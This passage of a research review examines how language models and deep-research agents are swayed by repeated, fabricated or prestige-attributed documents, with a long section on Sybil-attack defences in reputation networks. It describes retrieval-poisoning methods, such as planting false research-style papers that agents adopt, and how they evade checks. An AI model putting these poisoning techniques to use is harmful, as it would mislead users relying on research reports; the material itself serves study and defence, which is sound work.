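This experiment provides much cleaner evidence than GroupQA, although the true majority in the test was narrow. Two anonymous accounts with identical tables may have copied from each other, so a careful reader wouldn't give the second much weight either. The experiment shows that models overreact to copies, but it doesn't show how they would treat two research groups that each ran a trial and wrote it up differently.

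Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, found something similar by pressing models to abandon correct answers. (This is Yibo Hu, not the Jason Hu who wrote about synthetic consensus.) They tested six small open-weight models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered a question, saw six lines that each asserted the same wrong answer, and answered again. With no speaker named, the lines overturned 66.5% of correct answers, compared with 10.3% when the researchers only asked the model to double-check. Attributing the lines to numbered people lowered the figure to 57.4%, and attributing them to a panel of expert professors raised it to 79.4%. Presenting the wrong answer as a retrieved reference had about the same effect as the panel, overturning 80.4%.

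Repeating an unattributed line did not increase its effect when Hu and Qu varied the number of lines in a smaller test on two of the models. A single line overturned 91.6% of correct answers, while six identical lines overturned 74.7%. With named speakers, the figure rose from 51.3% for one speaker to 62.7% for six. Hu and Qu take this as a sign that repeated text can pass for a majority, but the largest effect came from a single line, with no repetition. These models seem to give way to any plain assertion, and the number of separate speakers has a small effect.

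### Copies when nothing disagrees

Repetition has far less effect when the documents contain no competing claim. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (Ross, van der Vegt and Koopman, 2026) tested four models of 1 to 12 billion parameters on questions about fictional events. Every document supported the right answer, and the study varied only whether the extra documents were exact copies, paraphrases, or written in other genres, such as a blog post or a news story.

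The 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 72.6% of questions correctly with one document, 72.1% with five copies of it, 71.6% with five paraphrases, and 87.8% with five documents in different genres. The other models also gained little or nothing from copies, but gained 11 to 24 points from varied documents. All four models did worse with a single paraphrase than with the original document, which may be because rewording loses detail.

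These results are consistent with the experiments on conflicting claims. Ross and colleagues measured whether a model can find a fact in its documents, and a copy is no easier to read than the original. The other experiments measured which of two claims a model accepts, so extra copies of one claim could influence the choice.

Ross and colleagues credit the gain to variety itself, and they showed that it persists when no document contains the exact wording of the answer. Their breakdown by genre suggests that a varied set may help mainly because it is likely to include one document that is easy to read. The same Llama model answered 84.6% of questions correctly with a single encyclopaedia-style document, compared with 61.9% with a single social media post, and the set of five always included an encyclopaedia-style document. The largest model did slightly better with that document alone (82.4%)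 than with all five (80.1%), although the comparison is rough because the sets of questions differ somewhat.

### Getting models to ignore copies

The obvious remedy is to delete duplicates before giving the papers to the model. If software recognised all forty mill papers on the supplement as versions of the same paper and kept only one, 12 of the remaining 21 papers would be positive, or 57% instead of 85%. If the mill had varied its wording enough, the software would keep all forty. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deduplication would solve the problem in their own test, where the copies are exact. They expect it to be harder in real collections, and they think it would be wrong to delete repeated information without regard to its source, presumably because some of it is genuine corroboration.

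They also told the models to assess the credibility of the sources and not to let simple repetition influence the choice. This reduced the effect of repetition, but usually not enough to restore the original order of preference among sources.

Further training worked better. The team started with two copies of Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google. The "teacher" stays unchanged and sees each table once. The "student" learns to give the same answer probabilities as the teacher even when one of its tables appears twice. Training minimises

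0.2 × D(teacher, student without repeats) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student with repeats)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The left-hand term keeps the student's ordinary behaviour close to the original, and the right-hand term penalises it for reacting to a copy.

The team combined this training with a prompt to consider credibility. When an unattributed claim appeared twice against a government source, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.55, a reduction of 79.2%. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. The training examples involved only newspapers and private individuals, so the improvement carried over to types of source that were not in the training data.

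This result is promising, but it covers only one small model, exact copies of tables and multiple-choice answers. Schuster and colleagues don't know whether it would hold in more realistic settings. The training also made the model treat two accounts with separate tables more like two accounts sharing one table. That is right if one account copied the other, but it would discard real evidence if two laboratories had each measured the same value.

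Naphade suggests deliberately retrieving documents that disagree, because repetition swayed models less when they had both sides. This would help with the supplement, since a search could find the null trials. It would help less with a claim that no honest researcher has tested, and it could make a handful of contrarian papers look like half the field.

### Statistics that cannot be true

Fabricated papers can also carry weight because they look like real research. A paper mill's trial report contains sample sizes, confidence intervals and p-values. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tested whether models notice when such numbers are impossible.

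The researchers gave six models a workplace message thread in which four sources estimated the same quantity: customer retention, the return on advertising, or the prevalence of a disease. In the key comparisons, one source disagreed with the rest, and the researchers varied whether that source gave its figure alone, with a plausible method, with the method and valid statistics, or with the method and impossible statistics.

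In the retention case, the impossible version had a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03% from a sample of 2,400. A sample of that size gives an interval about 3.5 points wide. In the advertising case, the message reported a p-value of 0.00003 for an experiment that splits 14 regions into two groups of seven. There are 3,432 ways to do that, so a p-value based on comparing all possible splits can't be smaller than 1/3,432, or about 0.0003.

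Pradhan and Goley measured the dissenter's influence as

influence = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (dissenter's figure − average of the other sources)

A dissenter has an influence of 0 if the model ignores it and 1 if the model adopts its figure. In one run, the dissenter put retention at 49%, while the other sources averaged about 82%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated 52% to 55%, an influence of 0.8 to 0.9, even though it had called the dissenter's narrow interval suspicious in its reasoning.

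Impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones, averaged over models and topics. Models did discount some bad work, such as sources using technical jargon unsuited to the question, which had hardly more influence than a bare claim. A sound description of a method seems to make models accept whatever numbers follow it.

The models were much better at catching some errors than others. When Pradhan and Goley showed them the dissenter's claim alone and asked for a statistical review, all six identified the retention flaw in at least 95% of reviews. Five of the six usually identified the flaw in the disease case, an implausibly high correlation, but GPT-5.4 did so only 20% of the time. No model identified the impossible p-value in more than 23% of reviews. The models also criticised every valid claim they reviewed, so a review counts as detecting an error only if it names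 the specific flaw.

In the message thread, the five models with readable reasoning questioned the retention interval in 12% to 29% of cases. In those cases, they still endorsed the source about half to three-quarters of the time.

Pradhan and Goley also used probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, to study two open-weight models. When a model read a claim alone, the probes separated valid from impossible statistics with scores of 0.87 and 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. In the four-source thread, they scored 0.52 and 0.56. This suggests that the models mostly don't check whether the statistics are possible in that setting, although their activity could still contain this information in a form that such probes miss.

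The researchers then told the models to evaluate all sources critically, which did not help. They also gave the models a checklist of the exact statistical errors to look for, which is more guidance than any real user could give. The "after" figures below are the starting values plus the reported changes.

| Model | Influence of impossible statistics, before → after checklist | Influence of valid statistics, before → after checklist |
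|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 |

With the checklist, both larger Claude models and GPT-5.4 gave impossible statistics roughly half the influence of valid ones. Without it, they had treated the two almost alike. A milder instruction, to verify that each source's statistics were consistent, helped Opus in the same way but reduced Sonnet's trust in valid statistics as much as in impossible ones. Pradhan and Goley call the outcome blanket scepticism, because every model that came to trust impossible statistics less also trusted valid ones less, but that label understates the checklist's benefit. In a literature full of fabricated trials, some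 loss of trust in honest papers may be acceptable, provided that fabricated ones lose more.

Checking for impossible or inconsistent numbers catches careless fabrication, but a competent paper mill would avoid such errors, since a forger who knows some statistics can choose figures that fit together.

### When one document is enough

A deep-research agent searches many times, takes notes and writes a long report, so it has more chances to catch a false claim than a model that answers at once. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested whether such agents catch false claims by adding false documents to the material available to two open-source agents, each running on three models. For each of 100 research tasks, they defined one false conclusion and counted the reports that endorsed it, excluding those that only mentioned it.

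No report adopted the conclusion without the false documents, but 54.7% did with one, 59.5% with two, 61.0% with three and 58.3% with five. Nearly all the effect came from the first document, whereas a model that weighed claims by document count would respond to each addition. Google's Gemini Deep Research responded more gradually. Its adoption rate was 27% with one document and 54% with three, then levelled off.

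One likely reason is that some of the false conclusions concerned methods or events that don't exist. Honest authors seldom write papers denying such things, so the agents may have found little that directly contradicted the false document. Nine null trials provide evidence against a false claim about the supplement, but there would be no such evidence against a false claim about an obscure gene that nobody else has studied.

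The format of false documents and the institutions they were credited to also mattered. False documents written like research papers succeeded 61.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% for those written like social media posts. In Gemini Deep Research, documents credited to prestigious institutions succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 8% for those credited to obscure ones. Paper mills sell authorship to people at real universities, so their papers have both advantages.

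Zhu and colleagues report that five models classed every document as false when checking each one separately using web search. The team had kept only documents that all five models classed as false, so the perfect score results from this selection. Still, a focused check could have exposed every document that misled the agents.

The team tested such checks in one of the two agents. Without them, it adopted the false conclusion in 60% to 76% of reports, depending on the model. Instructing the agent to corroborate important claims lowered the rate to 37% to 57%. Having another agent check the finished report claim by claim gave 20% to 58%, and using both measures gave 15% to 62%. For one model, the combination was worse than either measure alone, possibly because the checking agent searched the same contaminated collection and found the false documents again.

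### How far the tests resemble a medical literature

None of these experiments tested how a model weighs clinical trials. Naphade used web passages on questions that often have no settled answer, so a changed answer wasn't necessarily a mistake. Schuster et al. and Ross et al. used invented facts, so the models couldn't answer from memory, but they also lacked the background knowledge they would have about a real supplement.

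Forced choices may exaggerate some effects. Schuster and colleagues added an option to say that the question can't be answered, which was the correct response when two tables were equally plausible. Most models still chose one table's answer most of the time, and their preferences among sources persisted. However, the team didn't let models reason before answering, and a model that first writes out which sources support which answer might do better. Naphade found that asking for step-by-step reasoning barely changed the answers, but the models tested were not the strongest of their time.

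Many of the tested models were small, and newer models have superseded even the strongest, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. Findings on the effects of model size and capability are mixed. Across ten open-weight models, Naphade found that larger ones moved less in response to documents, with a fitted curve implying about a third less movement at 70 billion parameters than at 1 billion. Hu and Qu found the opposite within the Qwen family, where larger models gave up correct answers more readily. Zhu and colleagues found no steady relation between a model's general capability and its adoption of false conclusions. It is therefore unclear how far today's best models share these biases.

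### Retractions that models do not recall

Documents also influence a model through its training data, and one test of this used real papers. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open-weight models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles and asked whether each had been retracted. The models could not search the web. The articles were among the most discussed on social media, and journals had retracted them at least nine months before the models' training data ended, so that data could easily have included news of the retractions.

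OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B recognised 29 of the retractions (18%), Gemma 3 27B recognised 25 (16%) and DeepSeek R1 70B recognised 19 (12%). None of the three recognised the other 125 articles, which were most of the set. Often a model answered that nothing in the title or abstract indicated a retraction. When the models did recognise a retraction, they often gave the wrong reason for it.

False claims of retraction were rare. In a comparison set of 34,070 articles that had not been retracted, the models produced 28 such claims from titles and abstracts, against about 48,800 correct answers. So when an offline model labels an article as retracted, it is usually worth checking, but a missing label is almost no evidence that the article still stands.

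Thelwall also asked the models whether articles in the comparison set contained clear methodological errors. Gemma answered yes for at least 97% of articles in every journal, and GPT OSS did so for over 90% in most journals. This resembles what Pradhan and Goley saw when models reviewed valid claims. A system that lowered a paper's weight whenever a model reported such an error would lower the weight of nearly every paper.

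ERR News' *Effect of research paper mills enough to start affecting LLM query results* reports on Anton Sokolov, a doctoral student at Tallinn University of Technology who studies retraction records. Despite its title, the article reports no measurements of how paper mill articles change a model's answers. Sokolov cites a 2025 study in which a language model assessed retracted or questionable papers more than 6,500 times and never mentioned a retraction. This is probably the earlier study by Thelwall and others that supplied the list of 161 articles. Sokolov also preliminarily estimates that more than 20,000 papers flagged by a public screening tool had not been retracted as of June. Checking for retractions would not catch those papers.

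If publishers had retracted 34% of the mill papers on the supplement, removing all the retracted papers would still leave support at 80%. A model that relied on memory and recognised only 18% of those retractions would leave support at 84%. Even 18% is a generous estimate, because mill papers rarely attract as much attention as Thelwall's articles did.

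## What theory from computer networks guarantees against fake identities

Text screens and language models check papers one at a time, and both miss many bad ones. Computer scientists studying the Sybil attack assumed instead that nobody can tell a fake identity from a real one by inspecting it, and asked how much an attacker could still gain. Some of their answers are exact guarantees, but these depend on assumptions that a scientific literature only partly meets.

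### Making identities expensive

If no authority certifies identities, a system can at least make each one prove that it commands some resource of its own. Douceur considered three such tests. A computer checking newcomers can accept only replies that arrive within a short interval, which uses up bandwidth. It can give each newcomer a different block of incompressible data to store and later ask for excerpts. Or it can set a puzzle: given a random number y, find x and z such that

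the last n bits of hash(x, y, z) are all zero

A hash is a fixed scrambling procedure whose output nobody can predict without running it. Solving the puzzle therefore takes trial and error, and each extra bit doubles the work, while checking a solution takes one calculation.

All three tests limit an attacker only by its resources. An attacker with 50 times the resources of the weakest honest machine can pass as 50 machines, because the test must be one that the weakest machine can pass. If the tests aren't simultaneous, even an attacker with few resources can pass as any number of machines by reusing those resources for each new name. Storage tests are a partial exception, since the checker can keep asking for excerpts of the stored data, but honest machines would then have to devote most of their disks to the test.

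Vouching can fail even when the attacker can't get enough fakes accepted to vouch for more. Suppose a machine accepts any identity that three accepted identities vouch for. If the honest machines test newcomers at different times, the attacker can present a different identity to each group of three. With 1,000 honest machines, the attacker can get 333 identities accepted.

Douceur's unrealistic conditions are that all participants have nearly equal resources, everyone tests every identity simultaneously, and each identity needs more vouchers than there are faulty machines in the system. Many researchers seem to have agreed that no large system can meet them. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* reviewed 90 papers and found that about half either recommended certification or stated the problem without solving it.

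Science has resource tests too, although nobody designed them for this purpose. Trials are expensive, and a convincing report used to be decent evidence that somebody had paid for a trial. Journals charge publication fees, but a mill's customers can pay those more easily than a poor hospital can. Journals also assess manuscripts one at a time over many years, so a mill can reuse its staff and templates for each paper. Only two or three reviewers need to vouch for a paper, so a mill that can get its own reviewers assigned to its manuscripts can publish as many as it likes.

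### Copying the whole network

Another approach treats identities as nodes in a network and uses a reputation rule to score them based on the links between them. These links might be friendships between users or citations between papers. An attacker can create any number of links among its own fakes, so a useful rule has to prevent those links from raising the fakes' scores.

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms*, proved that symmetric reputation rules, a large class, can't guarantee protection against fake identities. The computer scientist Traupman defines a rule as symmetric if relabelling the nodes leaves the scores unchanged, so only the pattern of links matters. *A comparison of two trust metrics*, a student paper by Ruderman (2004), describes an attack that shows why these rules fail. The attacker creates one fake for every existing node and copies the links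 between the originals. The network then has two identical halves, so a symmetric rule must give each fake the same score as its original, and one of the attacker's fakes ties with the most trusted node.

Citation counts are symmetric in this sense, and so is the modularity measure that Shwed and Bearman used to judge whether a dispute was closing. A large enough mill could produce its own landmark trial, reviews that cite it and a few mild critics. No measure based only on the pattern of citations would reveal which literature was real.

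A seed, which is a node assumed trustworthy at the outset, makes it possible to distinguish the honest half of the network from the copied half. The rule spreads trust from the seed along links. The seed's copy is not assumed trustworthy, so the copied half receives no trust unless an honest node links to it. A link from an honest node to a dishonest one is called an attack edge.

Cheng and Friedman also showed that some rules with a seed are Sybil-proof. One treats links as pipes of limited capacity and scores each node by the maximum flow that can reach it from the seed. If flow can reach the fakes only through the attacker's own node, no fake can score higher than the attacker. But Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) point out in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that this guarantee applies to each identity separately. An attacker with a hundred fakes can still collect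 a hundred modest scores. That may be harmless for a user who wants only the most reputable seller, but a consensus estimate adds up many papers, so it needs a limit on the fakes' total influence.

### Random walks and where they start

PageRank, the method that Google's founders developed to rank web pages, models a surfer who follows links at random. At each step, the surfer has some chance, typically 15%, of jumping instead to a page chosen at random from the whole web. A page's score is the share of time the surfer spends on it. Researchers have also applied PageRank to citation graphs to measure academic reputation (Werthenbach and Pouwelse, 2022, *Survey on social reputation mechanisms*).

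Hopcroft and Sheldon (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time*, worked out how a page can raise its own score. Their result can be written as

PageRank = α × p / (1 − r)

where α is the chance of a jump at each step, p is the chance that a surfer starting from a jump reaches the page before the next jump, and r is the chance that a surfer who leaves the page returns before jumping. Other people's links largely determine p, but the page's owner can control r. If the page links only to a partner page, and the partner links only back, r is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72. The score is then 3.6 times what it would be if surfers never returned.

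Hopcroft and Sheldon propose ranking pages by p alone, which a page cannot change by altering its own links. Fake pages can still help if the surfer's jumps land on them. If a share ρ of all jumps goes to the attacker's pages, p can rise to (1 − ρ)p + ρ. When every jump returns to a fixed set of trusted pages, ρ is zero and creating fakes no longer raises a page's reputation. Personalised PageRank changes ordinary PageRank in the same way, but two pages can still raise their scores by linking to each other.

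Loops are less of a problem in citation networks because a paper can normally cite only earlier work, though a mill can make papers in the same batch cite one another. The random jumps are a bigger problem. If the walk can restart at any of the sixty papers on the supplement, two-thirds of the restarts land on the mill's papers. Restarting only at chosen seeds prevents this, and trust can then reach the mill only through honest papers that cite it.

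For personalised PageRank, Ruderman proved a limit on the fakes' total score, however many there are:

total for fakes ≤ (1/p − 1) × total for the honest nodes that link to them

Here p is the chance that the walk stops at each node, and the total on the right is the score of these honest nodes before the attack. If they hold 2% of all trust and p is 15%, the fakes can hold at most 11%. Raising p to 50% lowers that limit to 2%, but it also keeps trust close to the seeds, so the scores reflect little beyond the seeds' own links.

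An ordinary citation should leak much less trust than Ruderman's limit allows, because the limit covers honest nodes that send all their trust to fakes. A paper with 40 references, one of them to a mill paper, passes only a fortieth of its trust to that paper. If every paper holding that 2% were like this, the mill would receive about 0.3%. An occasional careless citation therefore distorts random walks less than the formal bound suggests.

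### Limiting the flow of votes

Advogato, a website for open-source programmers, used flow to decide which members to trust. Members certified one another, and the site gave each account a capacity based on its distance from the seed: 800 for the seed, 200 at the next two levels, 50 at the third and less beyond. Each accepted account used one unit and could pass the rest to the accounts it had certified. The site computed the maximum flow and accepted every account the flow reached.

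Fakes could receive flow only from "confused" members, Ruderman's term for honest members who certify fakes. A confused member with capacity c could let in at most c − 1 fakes, so the total number of fakes let in was at most the sum of c − 1 over all confused members. One confused member three steps from the seed could let in up to 49 fakes, and one next to the seed could let in up to 199.

Ruderman found that an attacker can weaken this guarantee by adding links, because capacity depends on distance from the seed and new links can shorten that distance. In his example, an attacker has fooled one member with capacity 400 and 400 distant members with capacity 1, so the bound is 399 fakes. The attacker then uses a fake certified by the first member to certify the other 400. This brings them closer to the seed, which raises their capacity to 25 each and the bound to 9,999. In a citation network,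 a mill could increase an obscure honest paper's capacity by citing it from a mill paper close to the seed.

*Sybil-Resilient Online Content Rating* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) presents SumUp, a system for counting votes on websites where users rate articles or videos. SumUp collects the votes through a single shared flow. Each voter can contribute one unit, and every vote must travel along trust links to reach the seed. If each link has a capacity of one, the number of bogus votes counted cannot exceed the number of attack edges, however many fake identities the attacker creates.

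But this also discards most honest votes, because a seed with five links can collect at most five votes. Giving every link more capacity would help the attacker just as much, so SumUp increases capacity only near the seed. The seed distributes a fixed number of tickets to its neighbours, and each node keeps one and passes the rest to nodes one step further away. In the designers' example, a node receives three tickets, keeps one and sends one along each of two outgoing links. Those links then have a capacity of two, while its third outgoing link, which gets no ticket, has a capacity of one. Once the tickets run out, every link further out carries one vote.

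An attack edge close to the seed can therefore carry many bogus votes. Tran and colleagues prove that this rarely matters if the attacker's position is random and the network is an expander, meaning every group of nodes has many links to the rest. In a network of n members with about √n tickets, the expected number of bogus votes per attack edge is then only slightly above one.

In tests on social networks from YouTube, Flickr and LiveJournal with simulated attackers added, SumUp collected over 80% of the honest votes and, on average, fewer bogus votes than there were attack edges. It performed much worse in a case where the seed itself had linked to an attacker. With 64 attack edges, it collected 350 bogus votes and only 45% of the honest ones.

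To repair such cases, the seed can mark a vote as bogus, and SumUp then penalises every link on the path that carried it. Penalising only the fake voter would be pointless, since the attacker can create another. The system gives no credit for good votes, because an attacker could earn it by voting honestly on things they didn't care about. In the bad case above, repeated penalties removed all the attack edges within about fifteen rounds. A citation system could similarly reduce the capacity of citations that led to a retracted paper, but this would also penalise honest authors whose papers lay on the path.

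Tran and colleagues also applied SumUp to votes from Digg, a news site where popular articles reached the front page. For 0.5% of popular articles, SumUp collected less than half the votes, which they took as a sign of attack. They inspected 30 of these articles, and half looked suspicious, for example because many voters had registered that day. Nobody knew which articles had been attacked, so this is weak evidence of accuracy. Most of the missing votes came from users outside the well-connected part of the network, as both newcomers and fakes would be.

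### Communities around the seed

In SybilGuard (2006) and its successor SybilLimit (2008), each member sends random walks through the network and accepts another member if their walks meet. SybilGuard limits the number of accepted fakes per attack edge to the order of √n log n in a network of n honest members, and SybilLimit reduces this to the order of log n. For a million honest members, ignoring constant factors, these limits are about 14,000 and 14. Both bounds apply only while attack edges are scarce, and the constant factors matter too much for the bounds to be useful for sixty papers.

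Both systems also assume that the honest part of the network is fast-mixing, meaning that after about log n steps a random walk could be at almost any honest member, regardless of where it started. If that is true, walks from honest members meet easily and seldom cross the few attack edges. If the honest members form separate groups with few links between them, a walk can stay in one group for a long time, so the other groups look like clusters of fakes when walks start from the seed.

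*An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses* (Viswanath, Post and colleagues, 2010) found that this difficulty is common to the whole approach. The existing schemes differed greatly in their details, but all of them in effect detected the community around a trusted node. They worked poorly in networks with strong community structure, and an attacker could do more damage by aiming its links at the trusted node's community.

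In *The Evolution of Sybil Defense via Social Networks*, Alvisi, Clement and colleagues (2013) accepted the connection to community detection and used it to set a more modest goal. They suggested that a user securely identify a trustworthy region nearby, without trying to classify everyone else as honest or fake. In science, this would leave distant papers unclassified. That seems fairer than calling them fabricated, but an estimate of consensus would still have to omit them or give them some weight.

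Whether a real network fits the assumptions depends on what its links mean. *SybilBelief* (Gong, Frank and Mittal, 2013) cites two contrasting cases. On RenRen, a Chinese social network, too many friendships linked honest users to fake ones for these defences to work. On Tuenti, a Spanish network that people joined by invitation, a similar defence performed reasonably well. The paper's own system can start from many labelled nodes, but it needs at least one in each honest community. In some tests, it still worked when 49% of those labels were wrong.

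### The price of tolerating fakes

*MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) aims to limit the total profit from creating fake identities without identifying them. It begins with three attacks on rules that use a seed. An attacker can arrange fakes in a loop so that a personalised PageRank walk visits them repeatedly. If a rule counts only whether the walk reaches a node, the attacker can arrange the fakes in a long chain, and each one gains some reputation. With maximum flow, the attacker can place many fakes side by side, each with a score as high as the attacker's own.

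MeritRank limits the first two attacks by stopping each walk with a fixed probability at every step. It also reduces the score of any node that most walks reach through a single intermediary, since fakes often connect to the network through just one link. Nasrulin and colleagues tested these rules on nearly three years of forum activity from MakerDAO, a cryptocurrency organisation. The network had 2,057 participants, and the simulated attacker was one of the ten members whom the seed trusted directly. Both rules limited the attacker's gains, but a third rule, which gave less weight to older activity, increased them because the attacker could always add new identities. A consensus estimate that favoured recent papers could similarly help a paper mill that publishes quickly.

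Nasrulin and colleagues conjecture that no reputation system can resist Sybil attacks, work without trusted parties, and reward any kind of contribution all at once. They support this with examples but don't prove it. They also report that stronger penalties make scores less informative, but they measure the loss by how far the scores move from their original values. A large change could be an improvement if the original scores were wrong, so their test doesn't show how much accuracy is lost.

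A small laboratory may connect to the rest of its field through one well-known paper, and MeritRank would penalise it just as it penalises a cluster of fakes. Choosing seeds also gives up the second property, because it requires trusting somebody from the start.

### Trust flow through the sixty papers

In the supplement, suppose the seed is a sound review article and trust flows from each paper to the papers it cites. The attack edges are the three citations from honest papers to mill papers. Without capacity limits, one of these citations could admit all 30 papers in the mill's cluster. If each attack edge has a capacity of one vote, the mill gets three votes.

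| Papers counted | Honest papers (positive) | Mill papers | Positive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every paper | 20 (11) | 40 | 85% |
| Trust flow that reaches every honest paper | 20 (11) | 3 | 61% |
| Trust flow that misses the two uncited null papers | 18 (11) | 3 | 67% |
| Trust flow that also misses the four null papers that mainly cite one another | 14 (11) | 3 | 82% |

Excluding 37 mill papers lowers the estimate from 85% to 61%, a large improvement for a rule that doesn't use the papers' contents. Excluding the remaining three would lower it only to 55%, the same estimate a perfect screen for fabrication would give.

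Most of the improvement disappears if trust fails to reach the poorly connected honest papers. No citation leads to the two uncited null trials, so a flow along citations must miss them. The two groups that mostly cite each other have some links to the rest, but those links may carry too few votes. Losing all six papers raises estimated support back to 82%, even though the flow keeps out nearly all the forgeries. The increase is this large because all six happen to be null trials. In real literatures, null results might well attract fewer citations than positive ones, which would also make the method overestimate support.

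The calculation also assumes that the attack edges are far from the seed. If the review itself cited a mill paper and that link could carry eleven votes, the mill would have thirteen votes in total and support would be 73%.

### A citation is not a vouch

SumUp's users are supposed to link only to people they trust to vote honestly, but a citation need not express such trust. Critics of Shwed and Bearman's method have objected that some citations are hostile. Hostile citations do harm here because a paper that exposes a fabricated trial will normally cite it, and a rule that ignores the wording of citations would treat that citation as an attack edge.

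Careless vouching makes attack edges easy to create. On Advogato, somebody opened an account under the initials of Richard Stallman, a famous programmer, and 288 users certified it at the highest level. One of them wrote that he was fairly sure the account was fake but thought Stallman deserved the credit. Authors who cite a paper after reading only its title are probably no more careful. One of the systematic reviews described earlier cited 13 retracted mill papers and so created 13 attack edges, although a systematic review would otherwise be a natural seed.

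SumUp's bound grows each time an honest author mistakenly cites another mill paper. If honest authors cited ten different mill papers on the supplement, support would be 70%. If they cited all forty, support would return to 85%, because the theorem would still hold but the bound would no longer exclude any of the mill's papers. A mill can also buy or trade for citations, so it partly controls the number of attack edges.

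Links between co-authors would be no safer. Many of the mill's customers have presumably written honest papers with honest colleagues. If each of the forty teams had one such colleague, there would be at least forty attack edges, enough for every mill paper to count.

The choice of seed can change the answer even without any forgery. If the seed were one of the four null papers that mainly cite one another, and the rule trusted only the seed's immediate community, estimated support for the supplement would be 0%. Whoever chose the seed might see no reason to look further, since those papers agree and cite one another as specialists do. Placing a seed in every honest community would avoid this, but someone has to decide which communities are honest, and a campaign with its own journal and review articles would look like another specialty that needs a seed.

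## What statistics says about evidence that is not independent

The network defences either count a paper or leave it out. Neither choice suits the eight survey analyses in the sixty-paper example, which are honest but rely on the same data. Together they provide some evidence, but less than eight independent studies would. Statisticians can calculate how much less if they know how strongly the analyses' errors are correlated.

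### The effective number of studies

Suppose n studies estimate the same quantity. Each study's error has variance v, and the errors of any two studies have correlation r. The variance of the studies' average is then

(n·v + n(n − 1)·r·v) / n² = v·(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m fully independent studies would have variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of studies:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

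In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) calculated how many independent sources would provide as much information as a given set of dependent ones. Twenty studies with a correlation of 0.3 provide about as much information as three independent studies (20/6.7). Treating them as twenty independent studies would make the reported margin of error 2.6 times too narrow.

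| Correlation between errors | 5 studies are worth | 20 studies are worth | 100 studies are worth | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

If each study's error has variance v and any two studies' errors have a positive correlation r, averaging more studies can never provide as much information as 1/r independent studies would. Each error consists of a part that all the studies share, with variance r·v, and a part of its own. Averaging more studies cancels out the separate parts but does not reduce the shared part.

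Adding a less accurate source to an average can improve it more than adding a more accurate one, if the less accurate source is less correlated with those already included. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) describes a formula by Hogarth for the correlation between the truth and the average of several experts' forecasts. If one expert's forecasts have a correlation of 0.6 with the truth, adding an equally accurate expert whose forecasts correlate at 0.9 with the first expert's gives an average with a correlation of only 0.62. Adding a less accurate expert (0.5) instead, whose forecasts correlate at only 0.2 with the first expert's, gives 0.71.

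The effective-number formula applies to studies that are equally informative and equally correlated. A polluted literature meets neither condition, because a mill's papers contain no information about the supplement and resemble one another far more than they resemble the honest trials. The formula is more useful within a cluster of similar papers than across the whole literature. For example, if the errors of the eight survey analyses have a correlation of 0.9, the analyses together provide about as much information as 1.1 independent studies.

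### Votes that share an error

The same problem arises when we count papers or experts as votes. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet considered voters who independently answer a yes-or-no question, each with the same better-than-even chance of being right. His jury theorem shows that as more voters are added, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100%.

A secret ballot does not guarantee that votes are independent in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never influence one another can still make the same mistake because they heard the same witness or learned the same methods.

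Suppose the shared evidence is sound three times out of four, and each voter then has a 70% chance of being right. The rest of the time the evidence is misleading, and each voter's chance is 30%. Overall, each voter is right 60% of the time.

| Voters | Majority is right, independent voters | Majority is right, shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 64% |
| 11 | 75% | 71% |
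| 101 | 98% | 75% |
| No limit | 100% | 75% |

Sharing evidence hardly affects the accuracy of three voters, but it caps the accuracy of a large group at 75%, because the group's majority follows the evidence, which is right 75% of the time. The correlation between whether any two voters are right is only 0.125 here, so a dependence too weak to notice in any one pair can make a large vote much less accurate.

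Some theorists try to save the theorem by holding the shared evidence fixed, since the remaining errors among voters who heard the same testimony may well be independent. But the theorem then requires each voter to be more likely right than wrong whatever the testimony was, even if a witness lied convincingly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a fundamental tension, because holding more facts fixed makes it more plausible that voters' errors are independent but less plausible that each voter is competent. It rejects the conclusion that huge groups are infallible and prefers the weaker claim that larger groups do better.

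Requiring more than a simple majority changes the effect of correlation. *Optimal Jury Design For Homogeneous Juries With Correlated Votes* (Kaniovski and Zaigraev, 2009) studies jurors who are equally competent and equally correlated, and shows that at a certain quota of votes, correlation does not affect the chance of a correct verdict. More correlation lowers that chance under a smaller quota and raises it under a larger one, because correlated jurors reach near-unanimity more easily. They also reach unanimous mistakes more easily, so a lopsided count of papers does not protect against error.

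### Whether varied evidence always confirms more

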